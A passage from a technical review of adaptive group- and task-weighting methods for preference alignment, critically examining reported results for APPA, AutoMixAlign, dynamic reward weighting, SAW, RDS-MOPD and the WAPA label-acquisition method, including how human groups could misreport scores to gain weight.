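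| OpinionQA ranking, Qwen | 0.218 | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

APPA beat both alternatives in nine of the eleven rows, usually by a few hundredths. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training itself. In the first row, for example, plain averaging raised the worst-served country's score by 0.140, and APPA added another 0.031.

The paper's headline result is that APPA improves the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging. This figure comes from Gemma's ranking of options on GlobalOpinionQA, where APPA scored 0.461 and plain averaging 0.359. The untrained model scored 0.434 on the same task, so APPA's gain over it is about 6%. Supervised training on the majority's answer had lowered the score to 0.329, and plain averaging recovered only part of the loss.

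The minimum rule did better than APPA for the worst-served group on two of the OpinionQA ranking tests (0.294 against 0.285 for Llama and 0.237 against 0.230 for Qwen), though APPA had the higher average score on both. On the OpinionQA distribution task with Qwen, which the table leaves out, the minimum rule had the higher average, at 0.823 against 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suggest that a model this small may respond too weakly to the reward for the weights to have much effect. On the OpinionQA ranking test with Gemma, plain averaging had the best average score, and none of the three rules improved on supervised training for the worst-served group.

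The first paper's results were less favorable to the method. On the ranking task, with the reward that worked best, plain averaging scored 0.47 for the worst-served country and adaptive weighting scored 0.45. The paper's discussion section gives 0.61 as adaptive weighting's worst-group score, but in the results table 0.61 is its average over all countries. A rule that used only the highest score any country gave each answer also reached 0.45 for the worst-served country. Because this rule favors whichever country likes an answer most and still matched adaptive weighting, the countries' preferences probably didn't conflict much. Srewa and colleagues also say that this dataset may make it relatively easy to satisfy different groups together.

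### How much the weights explain

Neither paper reports repeated runs or error bars, although Srewa and colleagues averaged their predictor's results over four random seeds. Reinforcement learning can vary a lot from run to run, so differences such as 0.315 against 0.312 mean very little. The consistency of APPA's lead is better evidence than any single comparison, but the three models aren't independent tests of the countries or the questions.

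The weights also seem too similar to explain some of the larger differences in score. On the GlobalOpinionQA distribution task, the worst-served country was only 0.005 to 0.010 below the average country before training, and 0.014 to 0.018 below it after APPA. A gap of 0.018 gives the worst-served country about 1.2 times the weight of an average one. Yet Qwen's average score was 0.824 with APPA and 0.726 with plain averaging, which was no better than the untrained model's 0.730. It seems more likely that the plain-average run failed to learn.

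Another possible cause is the scale of the rewards. With $N$ groups of equal weight, APPA's formula gives a combined reward about $N$ times smaller than the plain average. Srewa and colleagues rescale the rewards in each batch, which would remove this difference. But if they subtract the KL penalty before rescaling, the penalty counts for about $N$ times as much under APPA and keeps the model closer to its starting point. A run with equal weights in the adaptive formula would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the formula.

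The fairness index measures differences between countries on each question separately, so it doesn't show whether one country is consistently worse served. For all three models on this task, the index rose from about 0.94 to above 0.999, while the gap between the average country and the worst-served one grew. If two countries alternate between scores of 1.0 and 0.5, so that one scores 1.0 whenever the other scores 0.5, the index is 0.90 even though their averages are identical. The server would use the adaptive formula in this case, but would give the two countries equal weights because their histories are equal. On OpinionQA, where some demographic groups did start far behind, APPA narrowed the gap considerably, from 0.105 to 0.030 for Gemma. Plain averaging did nearly as well, ending at 0.037.

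Plain averaging does so well partly because the distribution task allows compromise. Suppose one country splits 80 to 20 on a question and another splits 20 to 80. The main reward on GlobalOpinionQA is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the model answers 50 to 50, it earns about 0.93 for each country. If it copies the first country's split, it earns 1.00 for that country and 0.72 for the other, which lowers the average to 0.86. A plain average therefore already favors the middle answer, and adaptive weights have little to correct.

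Ranking is scored more strictly, because an option earns credit only in its exact place. With four options, the credits are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from first place to last, so a model that swaps a group's top two choices scores 0.3. When countries disagree about the favorite, the model has to choose between them. This may be why APPA's largest percentage gain over plain averaging, the 28%, came from a ranking test. Advice on a contested question is probably closer to ranking than to reporting percentages, but Srewa and colleagues have not yet tested APPA on free text.

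The evaluation is also partly circular, because the predictor that supplies the rewards during training also supplies the correct answers in the test. Srewa and colleagues use it because no country answered every question, which leaves many pairs of country and question without a survey result. But if the predictor misjudges opinion in Egypt, APPA trains the model to repeat the mistake, and the test marks the mistake as correct. The scores in the table therefore measure agreement with predicted opinion. Testing against the survey results that do exist would show how much of the gain carries over to the actual respondents.

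### What a group could gain by scoring low

APPA relies on each group to report its scores honestly, and it gives more weight to groups that report low scores. In the experiments, a fixed program produced the scores, so no group could misreport them. Organizations with a stake in the model's behavior would have a reason to under-report. The following result is calculated from the published formulas and has not been observed.

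Suppose a group subtracts 0.1 from every score it returns. The differences between its scores stay the same, so it still expresses the same preferences among the answers. But its reward history gradually falls by 0.1, and its weight relative to every other group eventually rises by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7. The factor reaches 1.6 after three steps and 2.4 after ten.

The next table applies this to the three groups from before, with group A, the best served, as the one that under-reports.

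| Group A's reports | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (history 0.9) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 lower | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 lower | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

If the best-served group subtracts 0.3 from its scores, it gets the same weight as the group that really is worst off. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so a group can subtract only so much before some of its scores are cut off at zero. However, it could instead divide all its scores by ten, which keeps their order and stays within the range. This makes its signal ten times weaker, but if the group has a reward history of 0.9, it also multiplies the group's relative weight by more than 3,000.

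The threshold offers some protection against groups that slightly underreport their scores. If two groups honestly score every answer at 0.85 and 0.80, the index is 0.999 and the server takes a plain average. If the first group reports 0.75 instead, the index is still 0.999, so the group gains nothing. But if it reports 0.65, the index drops just below 0.99, and the adaptive formula switches on and eventually gives this group 82% of the weight, even though its honest scores were higher than the other group's.

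If every group subtracted the same amount from its reported rewards, the weights would not change, but no group could stop without losing weight. The developer could also no longer use the histories to judge how well the model serves any group. Voting rules that favor people who lost earlier votes give them a similar incentive to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

Federated training makes under-reporting harder to detect because the server can't compare the scores with the group's data. Subtracting each group's average from its scores, as P-GRPO does, would remove the benefit of a constant shift, but it would also remove the information APPA uses to tell which group is worse off. Park and colleagues address misreporting in their own setting with payments that make honest reporting each person's best choice. Their scheme isn't designed for APPA, where a low score also increases a group's weight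 in later steps, so the payments would have to offset that advantage too.

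## Balancing several goals: signals other than raw loss

GR-DPO, MaxMin-RLHF and APPA all respond to how high a group's loss is or how low its reward is. Researchers have tried a wider range of signals in the related problem of weighting goals or tasks, such as coding, safety and brevity, rather than groups of people. This research is the most developed work on changing weights while a language model trains, and most of its tests use standard benchmarks rather than opinion polls.

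Methods for weighting goals can also weight groups of people, because the update rules are the same and noisy measurements distort them in the same way. The justification for these methods applies less well to groups. A coding question and a request for advice arrive as different prompts, so one model can learn to handle both, much as a group-conditioned policy can give each group its own answer. Accuracy and brevity do compete within a single answer, as groups do under a shared policy, but a developer can trade one for the other without wronging anyone. If a method drops a group because progress on it has stalled, those people keep getting answers they don't want, which is more serious than the wordiness that comes from dropping brevity.

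### Excess loss

A group's excess loss is its current loss minus the loss that a reference model achieves on the same group. The reference model's loss stands in for the lowest attainable loss, so the difference estimates how much further training could help. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposed using excess loss to balance tasks, so that a task doesn't get extra weight just because its labels are noisy.

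The example again has one group that splits 60 to 40 on every question and one that splits 90 to 10. Their lowest possible losses are 0.67 and 0.33. The last two rows of the table show the result of applying multiplicative weights for ten steps with $\eta=1$, starting from equal weights and holding the losses constant.

| | Divided group (60 to 40) | United group (90 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 0.68 | 0.50 |
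| Loss of a perfect reference | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Excess loss | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Weight after ten steps, using raw loss | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Weight after ten steps, using excess loss | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Excess loss is the gap between a group's current loss and the lowest loss the model can reach for that group. Using it instead of raw loss shifts the weight from the group whose loss can fall by only 0.01 to the group that the model can still learn to serve better.

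When both groups share one policy, the choice of signal can change which response the model favors. In the earlier example, 60% of the divided group preferred A, 90% of the united group preferred B, and the worst-group objective produced no preference between them. Minimizing the larger of the two excess losses gives the divided group about 47% of the weight. This puts weighted support for A at 33%, so the model favors B, which is the more sensible compromise.

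Measuring excess loss requires a reference model for each group, and a poor reference can make a neglected group look well trained. If the united group supplied so few comparisons that its reference only reaches a loss of 0.49, its excess loss appears to be 0.01, so it gets no more weight than the divided group, although its loss could fall by 0.17. Small groups are the most exposed to this error, and they are often the ones that adaptive weights are supposed to help. A single reference trained on everyone's data doesn't solve the problem, because its training can also neglect a group and leave its loss on that group high.

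He, Zhou and colleagues estimate the excess loss without a reference model, using the shape of the loss around the current parameters. If $v_g$ is the task's gradient and $H_g$ its curvature, the estimate is $\tfrac12 v_g^\top H_g^{-1} v_g$, which is large when the loss is still falling steeply. They approximate the curvature from past gradients, so the method adds little computation. But the estimate only measures how far the loss is above a nearby optimum. A model on a plateau has a small gradient and looks fully trained, even if a much better solution exists elsewhere.

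### AutoMixAlign: one specialist for each task

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, applied excess loss to DPO. They first train a specialist model on each task's comparisons and record its loss on every one of them. Then they train a single generalist, using the specialists' losses as targets. With $k$ tasks, a batch $B_g$ from task $g$, the generalist's parameters $\theta$ and the specialist's parameters $\theta_g$, the signal and the update are

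$$e_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{z\in B_g}\max\{L(\theta,z)-L(\theta_g,z),\,0\},\qquad q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{e_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{e_h}},\qquad \alpha_g=0.9\,q_g+\frac{0.1}{k}$$

The last formula gives each task a minimum weight, which is 0.033 with three tasks. Clipping, which means taking the maximum with zero, also applies when the generalist is updated, so training on a comparison stops once the generalist does as well on it as the specialist.

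The method has two versions. The reweighting version draws equally from all tasks and scales each task's loss by $\alpha_g$. The resampling version draws from each task with probability $\alpha_g$ and divides $e_g$ by $q_g$ in the weight update to make up for drawing some tasks rarely.

The largest experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, on comparisons about general helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 39.2% before this training, 51.0% after ordinary DPO on the pooled data and 45.0% after DPO with equal sampling from each task. The next table compares the full method with versions that each lack one part.

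| Version | Reweighting | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.4% | 53.2% |
| Equal weights throughout | 52.6% | 52.1% |
| Weights fixed at their average from an adaptive run | 54.1% | 50.7% |
| No clipping in the model update | 52.6% | 51.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.42% compares the full reweighting method with equal sampling. Against ordinary pooled DPO, the gain is 3.4 points, and keeping the weights equal removes only about half of it. With reweighting, fixing the weights at their averages from an adaptive run worked almost as well, so the benefit there came mainly from finding good weights rather than changing them during training. The resampling results suggest the opposite, and the tables have no error bars, so it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

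Resampling has a clearer advantage when there are many tasks. Corrado and colleagues combined 10,000 harmlessness comparisons with ten small coding datasets, each treated as a separate task. The reweighting version drew only one example in eleven from the harmlessness data and never exceeded about 90% harmless answers in one pass. The resampling version drew from that data more often and reached almost 100%. A developer reweighting dozens of demographic groups would face the same problem.

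Training the specialists takes about as many updates as training the generalist, so the total compute is roughly that of two DPO runs, however many tasks there are. In these tests, the model trained without clipping overfitted the coding data and did worse on one coding benchmark than before training. When a group of people is divided, however, clipping brings back some of the disagreement that the subtraction was meant to remove. For example, if a group splits 60 to 40, a model that predicts an even split has a true excess loss of 0.02. Clipping sets the excess to zero on the 40% of comparisons where this model beats a perfect reference, which raises the measured excess to 0.11.

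The method also assumes that one model can match every specialist. This assumption is reasonable when each task has its own prompts, but a shared policy can't match every specialist when groups want opposite answers to the same prompt. The excess losses then never reach zero, and they partly measure conflict between groups.

### Dynamic reward weighting: favoring goals that help the others

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, base the weights on gradients. Each goal $i$ has its own reward, and $v_i$ is the direction in which training on that reward alone would move the model:

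$$I_i=v_i\cdot\sum_k v_k,\qquad w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k}}$$

The signal $I_i$ is the squared length of the goal's own gradient plus its agreement with the other goals' gradients. A goal therefore gains weight if there is still a lot to learn about it, or if learning it also helps with the rest. The weights can't run away if $\eta$ shrinks fast enough for its sum over all steps to stay finite. (A simpler method in the same paper keeps the developer's weights and raises the whole reward when a new version of the model improves on the best trade-offs so far, so it doesn't change how the goals count relative to each other.)

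In the main test, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve math problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They compared adaptive weights with three sets of fixed weights. For each setup, they averaged the results over the checkpoints that no other checkpoint from that setup beat on every goal. With GRPO, adaptive weights and the most accurate fixed weights both reached 83.6% accuracy, but adaptive weights gave slightly clearer answers and used 650 tokens instead of 831. With another reinforcement-learning algorithm, RLOO, adaptive weights again gave shorter and clearer answers, but were one percentage point less accurate than the best fixed weights.

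The weight on brevity fell quickly from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy. This shift makes sense when weighting goals, because the model learned to be brief early on while accuracy kept improving. But in two other models, shortening answers consistently reduced accuracy, and the method gained little. It works best in the easier case, where the goals are compatible.

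Rewarding agreement is a serious problem when the groups are groups of people. If three groups have gradients of length 1, and two point the same way while the third points in the opposite direction, the signal is 1 for each of the two that agree and −1 for the third. Every step then multiplies the third group's weight, relative to each of the others, by $e^{-2\eta}$. The common gradient descent method of Piratla and colleagues has a similar bias against dissenting groups. When all groups share one policy, either rule could give a modest majority almost complete control over it.

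### Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting: favoring spread

Gradient signals are expensive because the trainer must compute a separate gradient for every goal. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, propose Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, which needs only the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each reward in the current batch:

$$w_k=\frac{CV_k}{\sum_l CV_l},\qquad CV_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

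The ratio $CV_k$ is the coefficient of variation, a standard measure of relative spread. The reasoning is that once a model has mastered a goal, its answers all score about the same and the remaining differences are mostly noise, while a goal on which scores still vary gives the model something to learn from. The rule uses no information from earlier batches, so an unusual batch affects only one step.

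In the main test, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct formatting. Correctness leveled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the rule then moved weight to formatting, which the smaller model learned sooner than under equal weights. The rule had a small effect on overall accuracy, which with GRPO rose from 32.6% to 33.5% for the smaller model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for the larger one. On a summarization task, the total score for quality and brevity rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20. The rule added less than 3% to the time per training step, whereas the gradient method of Lu and colleagues added 159 to 189%.

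He, Bi and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time and warn that adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation. This matters more when weighting groups of people than when weighting goals, because Bradley-Terry reward models contain an arbitrary constant. If one group's scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another's average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.045, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20. Adding 1 to the first group's scores changes the weights to 0.57 and 0.43, although nobody's preferences have changed.

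The spread of a group's scores is also a poor guide to the group's need. A group that scores answers carelessly produces a wide spread. If a group wants a religious reply and every sampled answer is secular, it may give them all equally low scores, which leaves both its spread and its weight close to zero.

### Learning progress, fast or slow

Other methods set weights using the model's rate of improvement, but they use it in different ways. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh and colleagues give more weight to tasks that are improving slowly. They score each task by its recent improvement plus $\lambda$ times its reward, and tasks that score below the weighted average gain weight. A large $\lambda$ brings the method close to a strict worst-task rule, while a small one favors tasks that have stalled. On reasoning problems with checkable answers, the method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16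 to 28 points over standard GRPO, and by 6 points over DAPO, a stronger variant.

In GRPO, a prompt provides no training signal when all its sampled answers get the same score, so a task with many such prompts could have 30% of the weight but much less than 30% of the effect on the model. To correct this, part of Ramesh and colleagues' method fills each batch so that each task's share of the usable prompts matches its weight. A preference group could lose influence in the same way if its scores rarely differ between sampled answers.

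The D³-MOPD scheduler (Sun et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach and favors domains, such as math or code, that are improving quickly. It is for multi-teacher distillation, in which a small student model learns from several specialized teachers. The student writes answers, and the teacher for that domain supplies probabilities for each next word. The gap between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, measured by KL divergence, serves as the loss. According to *Nash-MOPD* (2026), the scheduler multiplies each domain's remaining gap by its recent rate of decrease, divides the result by the highest such score, and uses a softmax to set each domain's share of the prompts.

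A domain that has stopped improving scores zero, however large its gap. Limits on each domain's share of the prompts reduce this effect. In the five-domain version in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), each domain gets at least 10%, and a single leading domain can get at most about 42% before small random adjustments. Still, *Nash-MOPD* points out that the rule may neglect domains that improve slowly, and proposes giving more prompts to domains that need more examples for the same improvement.

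Favoring fast progress is a sensible way to allocate a limited training budget, but it is hard to defend as a way to weight groups of people. A group may be improving slowly because its data are scarce or because updates for other groups keep undoing its gains. Either way, the rule would cut the group's weight when it most needs help.

### Three instabilities under noisy signals

In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested group DRO as a way to set the weights in this kind of distillation. They tracked the weights across three domains (math, code and instruction following) and found three instabilities. Their method, RDS-MOPD, has a fix for each.

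Worst-case weighting can go wrong by reacting to differences in loss that are only noise. The domain with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. In more than half of the steps without a spike, its loss exceeded the next highest by less than one standard deviation of the noise. D³-MOPD had a similar problem, because dividing by the highest score gives the top domain a score of 1 even when its lead is tiny. Late in training, the share of math prompts swung between 17.5% and 65.1% although the student's gap to the math teacher barely changed. Chen and colleagues instead divide by the highest score or by four times its estimated error, whichever is larger, so the shares move towards equality when the evidence is weak.

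In spike hijacking, one burst of extreme readings has a lasting effect. The code domain's loss briefly rose to about 30 times its usual level, and its weight rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high. Multiplicative weights accumulate every reading, so at this experiment's step size, a single reading at 30 times the starting level multiplies a domain's relative weight by about 2.5, and that factor never fades by itself. The fix limits each new reading to between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median of the previous five and recalculates the shares from scratch at each update. In a replay with an artificial 64-fold spike, it reduced the shift remaining after 40 steps from 2.7 percentage points to 0.2.

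Protection is misplaced when weight goes to a domain whose loss is naturally high instead of one that is getting worse. With raw losses, group DRO eventually put all the weight on code and almost none on instruction following, which had slipped furthest from its best level. The new method therefore multiplies each domain's share by the ratio of its current loss to its lowest loss so far, capped at 2, and then rescales the shares.

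Comparing each domain with its own best level so far is a form of excess loss that needs no separate reference model, but it only guards against a domain falling below that level. If the model has served a group of people badly from the start, the group's best level is also bad, and the rule does not correct the problem.

The main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter student three times with each method. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, RDS-MOPD scored 26.7%, compared with 24.8% for D³-MOPD and 23.9% for group DRO. RDS-MOPD came first on five of the six benchmarks. The comparison with group DRO is only partly controlled, because group DRO changed the weights on the losses while RDS-MOPD changed how many prompts each domain received. In single runs that each removed one fix, the math score fell to 25.5% without the noise correction and to 26.2% without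 the protection for slipping domains. Removing that protection also raised one instruction-following score by a point, so the evidence for the protection is the weakest.

These problems are likely to be worse with people, because a small preference group supplies far fewer comparisons per batch than the hundreds of answers a domain had here.

### Which group each signal would favor

The signals can conflict completely in the same situation. For example, training might reach the following point with three groups, each served at least as well as at any earlier point.

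| Group | Current loss | Lowest possible loss | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.68 | 0.67 | None |
| Stuck | 0.60 | 0.33 | None |
| Improving | 0.50 | 0.33 | Falling steadily |

Weighting by raw loss favors the divided group, which training can hardly help. Excess loss favors the stuck group, and fast progress favors the improving one. Slow progress on its own favors the divided and stuck groups equally, because progress is slow whether the model has finished learning a group or failed to learn it. Comparing each group with its own best level favors none of them. The losses alone don't show which group the other two rules would favor, because one rule depends on how much each group's scores vary and the other on which groups' gradients align.

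Of these signals, only excess loss identifies the stuck group, which weighting by need is meant to find. It is therefore probably the best signal to start with for groups of people, provided that the developer checks each reference model on data it wasn't trained on and smooths the measurements before acting on them.

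## Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition: deciding whom to ask

The rules in the previous sections change how much a group's existing comparisons count. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead change whose preferences are accurate in the training data. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), is for developers who use a language model to guess most people's preferences because asking everyone costs too much. WAPA chooses which guesses to replace with real answers within the developer's budget.

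### Accurate labels as a form of influence

Each person has a written profile, and everyone gets the same prompts, each with two candidate answers. A small base model uses the profile to estimate the probability $p$ that the person prefers the first answer. The developer then buys a limited number of real labels. DPO trains the base model on all the comparisons, using the real label where there is one and $p$ otherwise.

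Every comparison counts equally in the loss and every person supplies the same number, so if each person is a preference group of one, the group weights never change. Buying labels changes how much of each person's data reflects that person instead of a model's guesses. In the main experiments, the base model guessed the recorded preference correctly only about 77% of the time. Doubling someone's weight in the loss would also double the influence of the wrong guesses, whereas buying labels removes them.

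AI guesses are also more accurate for some people than for others. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 people with "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to over 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20. On average, the twins' answers were no closer to the real ones than those of models given only demographic details, which suggests that the twins relied heavily on stereotypes. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that a model predicted the average views of political moderates best and did worse towards either extreme. Filling a dataset with AI guesses therefore probably misrepresents people with unusual views the most.

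Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, similarly found that underrepresented groups benefited least when a model inferred people's survey answers by looking for answers that predict one another well. The researchers therefore proposed asking people the questions on which the inferred answers fit together worst. WAPA adds an explicit rule for weighing an improvement for one person against an improvement for another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews methods that choose annotators for their expertise, whereas WAPA asks people about their own preferences and favors those whom the data represent badly.

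### The value of one question

WAPA measures how well the data represent person $i$ by a utility between 0 and 1:

$$U_i=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\ \text{not asked}}\mathbb{E}\big[(p_{ij}-Y_{ij})^2\big]$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons per person, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if person $i$ prefers the first answer to prompt $j$ and 0 otherwise. The squared error is called the Brier loss. A comparison with a real label contributes no error.

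The welfare function combines these utilities:

$$J=\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}$$

The developer sets a fixed priority $w_i$ for each person and a number $\rho$ of at most 1. At $\rho=1$, an improvement counts the same whether the person is well or badly represented. Lower values of $\rho$ favor people who are badly represented. At $\rho=0$, the formula adds weighted logarithms instead of powers. The positive constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the formula defined when a utility is zero.

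The value of asking person $i$ about prompt $j$ is then approximately the product of three factors:

$$\text{value}_{ij}\;\approx\;\underbrace{\frac{s_{ij}}{M}}_{\text{expected error removed}}\times\underbrace{w_i}_{\text{fixed priority}}\times\underbrace{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}}_{\text{current disadvantage}}$$

The first factor depends on a label that nobody has yet, so WAPA estimates it. Three larger reference models predict the person's choice, and WAPA averages their predictions into a probability $\mu$. The expected error is

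$$s=\mu(1-p)^2+(1-\mu)p^2=(p-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu)$$

If the base model gives a probability of 0.9 and the reference models average 0.3, $s$ is 0.57, so the question is well worth asking. If both give 0.9, $s$ is only 0.09. If both give 0.5, $s$ is 0.25, because even a correct estimate of 50% leaves the person's choice unknown.

The third factor is larger for people who are represented worse. Suppose two people have utilities of 0.78 and 0.88, with $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the values in the main experiments. The factors are $1.28^{-6}=0.227$ and $1.38^{-6}=0.145$, so the same expected correction counts about 1.57 times as much for the first person. This ratio would be 1.91 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 1.39 at $\varepsilon=1$, so choosing $\varepsilon$ is partly an ethical decision.

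WAPA picks the question with the highest value, raises that person's estimated utility by $s_{ij}/M$, and repeats until the budget runs out. Each further question to the same person is worth no more than the one before, because the most useful questions come first and the person's disadvantage shrinks. Ding and colleagues used this property to prove that picking the best question at each step maximizes the estimated welfare exactly. The proof does not cover true welfare, which depends on whether the reference models are right.

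### Disadvantage fades, designated importance does not

The second and third factors give someone extra weight for different reasons. The factor for current disadvantage weights people by need, so the extra weight disappears as the developer repairs the disadvantage. Once the first person's utility has risen from 0.78 to 0.88, the factor of 1.57 no longer applies.

Designated importance comes from the purpose of the product. Ding and colleagues give the example of an educational assistant for guided practice, whose developer might favor students who prefer guiding questions to short answers. The reason for favoring these students is just as strong once the data represent them well, so $w_i$ stays the same however many labels they supply. A developer can measure disadvantage, at least roughly, but has to justify designated importance by argument.

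The two factors multiply, so one can offset the other. Suppose a developer doubles a target group's priority and sets $\rho=-5$. If two questions would remove the same expected error, a member of the target group with a utility of 0.94 has the same claim to a question as someone outside it with a utility of 0.78. At $\rho=1$, the third factor is always 1, so the target group's claim stays doubled whatever its members' utilities are.

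At the other extreme, Ding and colleagues proved that if a single allocation is best for the worst-off person, a sufficiently negative $\rho$ selects it whatever the fixed priorities, just as the worst-off rule behind MaxMin-RLHF would. A $\rho$ of −5 is probably far from sufficient. For example, with 77 people of equal priority, if the best allocation gives the worst-off person 0.880 and the next best gives 0.879, the theorem guarantees this result only when $\rho$ is below about −6,000.

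WAPA treats a label as evidence of what someone prefers, so a confident and correct guess is nearly as good as an answer. Neither of its two factors counts being asked as valuable in itself. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a view in which annotators have some authority, like a miniature legislature for their community. On that view, people whose answers the models predict perfectly would still lose something under WAPA, because it would rarely ask them anything.

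### What a 20% budget buys

The main experiments used Roleplay, a dataset of invented personas from *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025). A language model chose the answers these personas prefer, so acquiring a "human" label here means revealing one that an AI produced. Ding and colleagues used four collections, one each for Africa, Asia, North America and Europe, with 67 to 77 personas per collection and over 600 comparisons per persona. The target group was a random tenth of the personas. The base model was Qwen3-4B, and the reference models were Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

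The table shows the utility of the training data for the African personas, in percent, before training. The worst-represented tenth can contain different personas in each row.

| How the 20% was chosen | Average | Worst-represented tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels bought | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal priority, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
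| WAPA, double priority, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Assigning a group higher priority shifted far more labels than disadvantage did. Doubling the target group's priority at $\rho=1$ gave that group, about a tenth of the people, over a third of the labeling budget. Roughly 70% of their comparisons then had real labels, compared with under 15% for everyone else. Across the four collections, the target group's utility rose by 9 to 10 points, while utility fell both on average and for the worst-represented tenth. With the priority still doubled, lowering $\rho$ to −5 raised the average by 0.4 to 0.6 points and the worst-represented tenth by 1.2 to 1.5 points, but reduced the target group's utility. With equal priorities, the same change in $\rho$ raised the worst-represented tenth by at most 0.3 points.

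Ding and colleagues also tested the selection step on OpinionQA, with 3,130 real respondents from four regions of the United States. The initial guesses were much worse, with average utilities of 42 to 44%. Moving from equal priorities and $\rho=1$ to double priority and $\rho=-5$ raised the target group's utility by 8 to 10 points and that of the worst-represented tenth by 1 to 3 points, with an average loss of about half a point.

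The researchers then trained models on the four Roleplay collections and measured how well they predicted preferences on new prompts. With double priority and $\rho=-5$, the 20% of labels WAPA selected recovered 75 to 86% of the average gain from labeling everything, both for personas in the training data and for new ones. But the gain from full labeling was only 1.4 to 1.9 points, and labeling randomly chosen comparisons recovered 36 to 43% of it. Labeling the comparisons on which the base model was least certain recovered 40 to 49%, hardly more than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares selection based partly on uncertainty with random selection at equal budgets, likewise notes that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive when a model starts out strong.

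The recovered share also depends on the base model. With Llama-3.1-8B, WAPA recovered only about 30% of the gain from full labeling on the two collections tested, although its gain in points was larger than with Qwen. Full labeling improved the Llama model by over 6 points, so there was much more to recover.

Developers might be able to get some of WAPA's advantage without asking anyone. Almost all of its gain in average data quality comes from the term for disagreement between the base model and the reference models, $(p-\mu)^2$. On the African personas, replacing the base model's guesses with the reference average raised the data's utility from 81.9% to 85.3%, nearly as much as collecting a fifth of the labels at random. When every method used the reference average for the labels it hadn't collected, WAPA's lead over random selection at equal priority fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. A developer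 should therefore probably use the best available guesses first, and judge WAPA by what it adds to them.

Ding and colleagues also had 13 people rank free-text answers from models trained with equal priorities, using 96 pairs of persona and prompt. WAPA's mean rank was 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.31 for full labeling and 2.75 for random selection. This is weak support, because the raters were judging what would suit an invented persona, and on the 20 cases with several raters, they agreed about which of two answers was better only 48% of the time.

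### Why the priorities hardly changed the trained models

The welfare settings greatly changed the data but barely changed the models. Ding and colleagues trained models under four settings on two collections. The table gives utilities, in percent, on new prompts for the same personas. The last two rows show the models trained with no real labels and with all of them.

| Target group's priority | ρ | Target group, North America | Target group, Africa | Worst tenth, North America | Worst tenth, Africa |
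|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 85.18 | 84.00 | 80.26 | 81.12 |
| Double | 1 | 85.08 | 83.90 | 80.27 | 81.25 |
| Equal | −5 | 85.07 | 83.98 | 80.36 | 81.21 |
| Double | −5 | 85.12 | 83.98 | 80.25 | 81.23 |
| AI guesses only | | 84.06 | 82.25 | 78.45 | 78.40 |
| All real labels | | 85.24 | 84.06 | 80.72 | 81.82 |

No measure differs by more than 0.13 points between the four settings. At $\rho=1$, doubling the target group's priority lowered that group's result by 0.10 points in both collections, although it raised the quality of the group's data by 9 to 10 points.

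One reason is that every real label improves the data by replacing a guess about one comparison, but it improves the model only if the model learns something from it about other comparisons. The model may learn the same thing from other people's labels. The policy is group-conditioned because its prompt includes the persona's profile, and much of what it learns is how to connect any profile with a preference. Personas that supplied no training data gained about as much as those that did.

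The dataset makes such sharing easy. Singh and colleagues designed the personas' preferences to overlap and regenerated data when the personas disagreed too much. They also left out questions about values and focused on preferences about topics such as travel. People who disagree about religion or politics would probably learn less from one another's labels, so it would matter more whom the developer asks.

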